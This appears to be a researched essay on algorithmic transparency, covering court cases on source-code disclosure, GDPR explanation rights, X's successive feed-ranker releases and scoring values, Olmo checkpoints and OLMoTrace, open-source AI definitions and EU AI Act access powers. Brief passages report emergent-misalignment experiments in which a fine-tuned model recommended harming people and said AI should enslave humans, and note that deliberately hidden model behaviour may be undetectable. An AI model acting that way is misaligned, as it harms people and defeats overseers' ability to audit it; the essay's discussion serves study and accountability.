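In *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy* (2019), the law professor Sonia Katyal objects to companies using trade secrecy to hide code that affects people's rights. Patents protect inventors in return for publishing their inventions, but software companies can copyright their programs and still keep the source code secret. Katyal argues that the law should limit this secrecy in areas such as criminal justice and public administration. The New York case supports her argument, since a defendant can't properly challenge DNA evidence without knowing what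 the program did with the DNA.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford are more sceptical. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), they warn that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and may understand it without having the power to change anything. Organisations can also bury important facts in a mass of disclosed material, and a system may change after its disclosure. Ananny and Crawford suggest examining the whole system of people and machines, not only the program. In the Spanish case, this would include the complicated forms and the companies that enter the data. Civio itself blamed the low number of beneficiaries on the application process and the lack of information as well as on the software, and even perfect code would not have fixed those first two problems.

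Their argument shows that disclosure isn't enough, but it's a weak reason to withhold code. Civio could publicise errors and go to court without access to the code, but it needed information from inside the program to do so effectively.

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), Joshua Kroll argues that no system is wholly beyond understanding, because someone chose its purpose, designed it and decided that it was good enough to use. He blames the organisation if nobody can explain those choices. He wants organisations to record their assumptions and tests and show why they thought the system was fit for use, instead of explaining every output.

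This applies well to BOSCO, where the specification and test cases were such records and were enough for Civio to identify errors. It applies less well to a learned model's unexpected behaviour. Developers could fully document why they fine-tuned a language model on insecure code and still not expect it to recommend harming people, as happened in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Kroll could reply that they should have tested it more widely before judging it fit for use. That seems right as a standard of responsibility, but it doesn't explain the model's mechanism. A network's complexity doesn't excuse organisations from keeping records, even though good records don't guarantee that anyone understands the network.

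Organisations also object that people who know a rule will game it. If a tax office investigates everyone who claims more than 5,000 euros in expenses, and taxpayers find out, many will claim 4,990. The objection is stronger when people can easily change an input without changing what it is supposed to measure. Lipton's borrowers could exploit a published formula by asking for higher credit limits, which would improve their debt ratio. A household applying for the electricity discount has less opportunity, because the criteria, such as the number of children, are already public law and BOSCO checks them against official records.

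The trade-secret objection is strongest when a company has spent a lot on a program that competitors could copy. The usual reply is to disclose in stages. A court or regulator sees everything, independent experts see the code under a duty of confidentiality, and the public gets a summary or, once the risk has passed, the code itself. The Tribunal Supremo proposed similar precautions, such as forbidding Civio to distribute the code or use it for other purposes. The EU's AI Act also gives authorities some inspection powers.

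In an extreme case of restricted access described by AlgorithmWatch, German officials let a man see the code of an auditing tool, but only on a screen at the ministry. He could presumably read it, but it would be hard to run tests or ask other experts for help. New York took a more practical approach, in which a defence expert first studied the code of a DNA program under a court order that kept it confidential. The judge lifted that order in 2017, after ProPublica had asked for access. Confidential review can protect a legitimate secret while still allowing real tests, but the public then depends on the reviewers' competence and independence, and would have little reason to trust the result if an agency chose its own reviewers.

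National practice also varies, and the Spanish judgment doesn't bind courts in France or the Netherlands. According to *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article by FSFE, a European group that campaigns for free software, French law treats source code as a government document that officials must release in certain circumstances. The article also reports that legal proceedings in the Netherlands left the code of parliament's video app unavailable to the public.

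### Whether a formula counts as an explanation

Civio wanted to check a rule that applied to everyone, but a person who has been rejected usually wants to know what happened in their own case. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

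A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached this result, and an Austrian court found that it gave her too little information. The dispute was then about what the agency had to tell her and whether it could withhold details as trade secrets.

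The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Merely providing a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

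An invented formula shows the difference. Suppose an agency approves anyone with a score above zero:

```
score = 0.004·monthly income − 1.5·missed payments − 6
```

Someone with a monthly income of 1,600 euros and one missed payment has a score of 6.4 − 1.5 − 6 = −1.1. The agency could tell her that she would have been approved without the missed payment, since her score would then have been 0.4. That is more useful to most people than the formula, especially if the real one has hundreds of terms. But she would also have been approved with about 276 euros more income a month. The agency can choose which fact to mention, and without the formula she can't check either one or find out whether the rule treats other people differently.

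The Court of Justice partly addressed this problem in its ruling on trade secrets. A company that considers some of the information secret has to give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not automatically deny access because a trade secret is involved. The authority can examine material that the applicant may never receive, but the judgment doesn't require it to audit the whole system.

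The two courts appear to disagree because they were answering different questions. The Spanish judges found an explanation insufficient and ordered the disclosure of code, while the European judges found that a formula alone could not replace an explanation. The Tribunal Supremo pointed out that the duty to explain an automated decision is not the same as a duty to disclose source code. An applicant needs a short account of her own case, while an organisation checking for errors needs the full rule. A company can produce both from the same code if the program is hand-written. With a neural network, it may have to base even the short account on experiments that change the inputs and record the model's outputs.

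## Releasing learned weights and training records

Outsiders can run experiments on a neural network only if they have it, and companies seldom release all of it. X (Twitter until 2023) has published code for its main feed several times, leaving out different parts each time.

### Scoring a post in 2023

Twitter first published the code on 31 March 2023. For each user, the system gathered posts, predicted how likely the user was to react to each one in various ways, and ranked the posts by a score:

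```
score = sum of (value of action × predicted probability of action)
```

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this formula the most important part of the release because no major social network had published its own before. Platforms often change the value assigned to each action, so Twitter stored these values outside the code and had to publish them separately.

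Accounts of these values disagree, apparently because Twitter soon replaced them. On the day of the release, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the later values as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click on a profile. The two versions are easy to mix up because a reply was worth 27 retweets in the first and 27 likes in the second.

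Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of retweeting it, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.5% chance of clicking on the author's profile. With the later values, the post's score from these four actions is

```
0.5·0.10 + 1·0.02 + 13.5·0.01 + 12·0.005
= 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 + 0.06
= 0.265
```

In this example, a reply is ten times less likely than a like but contributes just over half of the score. The probabilities are invented because Twitter did not release the models that predict them. Narayanan explains that releasing those models or their training data would violate users' privacy. Nobody outside the company could therefore work out why a particular post appeared in a particular person's feed.

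Twitter did release code for training the models and suggested trying it on simulated data, which is useful practice for engineers but doesn't show what the real feed amplifies. Twitter withheld even the training code for most of the models that detect rule-breaking posts, so that people couldn't use it to evade detection. Narayanan considered this a serious gap because platforms increasingly make borderline posts less visible without telling their authors.

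Even when a rule is visible in the code, its effect on what people see may not be. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. As Narayanan points out, this doesn't mean that two to four times as many people saw them. A higher score leads to more views, which lead to more reactions and further changes in the score, and only Twitter could measure the result.

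### A new ranker with fewer published details

On 20 January 2026, X published code for a new system, whose ranker is a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model by Elon Musk's company xAI. The 2023 system also used a neural network, with about 48 million parameters. Twitter's *the algorithm*, the description that came with the 2023 code, calls it a "Neural network for ranking candidate tweets", and the scoring formula used predicted probabilities. Some reports nevertheless treated the use of a neural network as the main novelty of the new system, and Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, said in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the old system had calculated scores from actual numbers of likes and shares.

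The inputs changed more. The old ranker used about 6,000 input variables, many of them designed by hand by engineers, according to *Reference & Glossary*, part of an online guide to the 2023 code. The new ranker receives a record of what the user has recently liked, replied to and shared, and has to learn which parts of it matter. An outsider could read the old list of variables to see what the network might be using, but the record of interactions gives far fewer clues.

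X also published less about the scoring than in 2023. PPC Land (2026) found that the January release listed 15 actions without their values and omitted the trained weights and the data. The release also lacked the code for advertisements, which Musk had promised ten days earlier. According to Engadget, X said it had left out the values "for security reasons".

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the release was "redacted" and gave the false impression that people could use it to audit the feed. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted the training data, because a model that learns from biased data may be biased even if its developers design it carefully. Lazzaroni builds simulated social networks and had hoped to include X's ranker in them, but he lacked the trained model, although he had the code to run it.

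In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann of the Hans Bredow Institute (Leibniz-HBI) argues that preferences once visible in the code are now in the trained model. He says X no longer needs to write a political slant into its program, because the model has learned that angry posts attract reactions and that right-wing populists write many of them. This is plausible, but nobody could check it from the January release, because that would require the trained model.

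### The updates of May and August 2026

Musk had promised new releases every four weeks, but the next major update came after sixteen weeks, on 15 May. Its additions included code for placing advertisements, code for classifying posts, and a program that runs the search for posts and the ranking together (X, 2026). X also supplied a small trained model with two layers, so people could run this program without training anything. The release still left out the values in the scoring formula. Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, reports that the Rust code referred to more than sixty named settings, such as the value of a like, in a file that X had not included.

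X published the values on 13 August, according to Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, which says that X also released the code for training and running the ranker, as well as its visibility filters. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a report that the published code became 10 to 15 times larger. X provided synthetic data and scaled-down settings so that people could try the code, but does not appear to have released the live ranker's weights.

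| Material | 2023 | January 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the actions | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Code for training the ranker | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Weights of the live ranker | No | No | No | No |
| Real training data | No | No | No | No |

A like is still worth 0.5 and a repost (formerly a retweet) 1, but a reply is now worth only 5. Copying a post's link is worth 20. The table shows how such changes affect two invented posts, counting only likes and replies. A user has a 40% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 10% and 3%.

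| Version | Value of a reply | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | 27 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Later in 2023 | 13.5 | 0.335 | 0.455 |
| August 2026 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The predictions are the same in every row, but B ranks first with either set of 2023 values and A ranks first with the new ones. Someone with the trained model but not the values could not tell which post a user would see first. The order can also depend on the user's relationship with the authors. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code, explains that an original post gets a reply value of 20 instead of 5 if its author and the user follow each other. If both posts here were original and the user and each author followed each other, B would rank first again, with a score of 0.65 against A's 0.40.

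Many people soon concluded, wrongly, that one report cancels 468 likes, because a report has a value of −234 and a like has a value of 0.5. The next day, X added a comment to the code explaining that the values multiply predicted probabilities rather than counts. According to Antipov, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the predicted like adds 0.05 to the score and the predicted report subtracts 0.023. Social Media Today nevertheless described the values as points per action.

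The code also settles details that a summary can blur. X lowers the score of each further post by the same author so that one person can't fill the feed. Antipov describes this as a multiplier that decays by 0.5 but never falls below 0.25, which suggests 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for the first three posts. JOPR gives 1, 0.625 and 0.4375, which fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75·0.5^n, where n is the number of earlier posts by that author. With the same two settings, the formula gives the second post a score 25% higher than Antipov's description suggests.

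Some of the code partly fills the gap that Narayanan identified in 2023. X applies stricter visibility rules to posts from strangers than to posts from accounts the user follows. For example, if a filter marks a post as likely spam, its author's followers may still see it, but X stops recommending it to anyone else. Authors who had lost their wider audience without explanation could now see how that might happen. X also began testing a tool that lets some users download monthly totals of the labels applied to their accounts and posts.

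Nobody outside X can confirm that the live feed uses the published code and values. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), an analysis of the May release, notes that X can change the values while the system is running. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July Musk promised to open X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check it against the running system. The August release covered the feed, and no third-party check seems to be public yet.

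### What weights, data and checkpoints add

From the code, outsiders can learn how a developer arranged a network and which rules surround it. With the weights, they can run the trained network on inputs of their choice, ablate its parts, decompose it or train it further. Much of the research on sparse autoencoders depended on companies releasing weights, as Google did for Gemma 2 and Meta did for Llama 3.

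With X's live weights, researchers could partly test Wiedemann's claim. The ranker identifies posts and authors by learned lists of numbers, so researchers could take a volunteer's history, change the author of one post, and compare the predicted reactions. This would show whether the model favoured certain politicians for users who had shown no interest in them. But the ranker also stores learned numbers for individual users, which makes Narayanan's privacy objection hard to dismiss. A regulator or research institute could run the tests in a secure facility without putting the weights on the internet.

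Weights don't show where a behaviour came from. If a language model scores 90% on an exam, it may have learned the subject, or the questions may have been in its training data. Someone with the data can search it for the questions. They can also see which languages, authors and opinions were common in training, and train a second model to see whether a result recurs. For recommendation systems, Narayanan considers data much more important than code. He expects two models trained on the same data with different algorithms to behave more alike than two trained with the same algorithm on different data.

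The most complete releases include checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different points in training. Researchers can use them to find out when an ability appeared, and then examine the data used in training at that point. They can also restart training from a checkpoint with some of the data changed. This is the most direct way to test whether particular documents caused a behaviour, and it takes far less computation than training from the beginning.

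The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation, publishes all of this for its Olmo models. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, comes with its training text, code, final weights and checkpoints from each stage. The version with 7 billion parameters was trained first on nearly 6 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and programming. A researcher who suspects that something in the second set caused a problem can remove it and retrain from the last checkpoint of the first stage, using less than 2% as many tokens as that stage did.

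### Tracing an answer to the training text

In 2025, the institute also released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches an Olmo model's training data for passages that match its answers. It works in three steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
2. Keep the stretches least likely to match by chance. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens, and the lowest products win.
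3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each remaining stretch, and put those most relevant to the whole conversation first.

Reading trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the institute prepares an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. For the text "the cat sat on the mat", the index is

| Position | Text from there on |
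|---|---|
| 2 | cat sat on the mat |
| 6 | mat |
| 4 | on the mat |
| 3 | sat on the mat |
| 1 | the cat sat on the mat |
| 5 | the mat |

To find "the mat", the program compares it with the entry in the middle of the list. The phrase comes later in the alphabet, so the program discards the first half. Each comparison halves what remains. At the tool's launch, the data for the largest Olmo model had 4.6 trillion tokens, and 43 comparisons are enough to search a list of that length.

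A match is useful for checking whether the model has copied a passage or for judging the reliability of a page that makes the same claim. The tool's developers warn that a match doesn't prove the page caused the answer. The model may have learned a fact from many pages that word it differently, and the tool would find none of them.

The experiments on emergent misalignment show that the training text that matches a model's output can be very different from the text that caused it. After training on insecure code, a model claimed that AI should enslave humans. A word-for-word search for that claim would probably find science fiction rather than the insecure code.

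Even with complete weights and code, outsiders may not find a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, no feasible test can detect it.

### The dispute over "open source" AI

X published its code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it, so the code is open source by the usual standard for software. It is less clear whether the whole system is open source, because users can't run or modify the live ranker without its weights.

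The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a separate definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them. Developers don't have to release all the training data, but they must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and say where to get any data that is publicly available or for sale.

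The Initiative argues that this exception is needed because some data can't legally be shared. A hospital, for instance, may be allowed to train a model on patients' records but not to publish them. Critics such as the Software Freedom Conservancy replied that a system isn't open source if people can't reproduce it or study what shaped it. The Free Software Foundation likewise holds that a machine-learning application is free only if its training data are free too, though it accepts that there can be good moral reasons to withhold some data.

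Meta, by contrast, objected that no single definition of open-source AI exists. It calls its Llama models open source, but their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and Meta has not released the training data. The Initiative doesn't accept Llama as open source.

The critics have the better argument if the purpose is to understand a model. No one can tell from a description of the data whether it included a particular exam question, and a tool like OLMoTrace needs the data itself. The Initiative's position makes more sense if the purpose is to let people build on a model, because weights and code are usually enough for that. X could meet the Initiative's definition by releasing the ranker's weights and describing its data properly, if it could solve the privacy problem with the weights, but the stricter definition would require it to publish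 records of its users' behaviour.

### What European authorities can demand

Regulators can sometimes obtain material that a company would not publish. The EU's AI Act gives them two sets of powers, depending on the kind of system.

Article 74 covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Once the requirements for such systems take effect, national authorities can demand full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing. They can demand the source code only if they need it to check whether the system meets the requirements, and only after tests based on the other material have proved insufficient.

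That order makes sense for learned systems, because the data and tests are usually more informative than the code. But the article doesn't specify whether "source code" includes the weights. An annex to the Act, on the independent bodies that certify some systems, explicitly mentions trained models and their parameters, so a company could argue that Article 74 covers only the program text.

Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, if a company's documents are not enough to show compliance with the law, or to investigate serious EU-wide risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code". It has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide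 annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Neither the Commission nor a national authority seems to have announced a demand for code or model access under these articles.

The Commission has relied on another law, the Digital Services Act, for X's feed. In January 2025, it asked X for internal documents about its recommendation system and for access to some of its technical interfaces. The Commission could also use such requests to determine whether X uses the values published in August.
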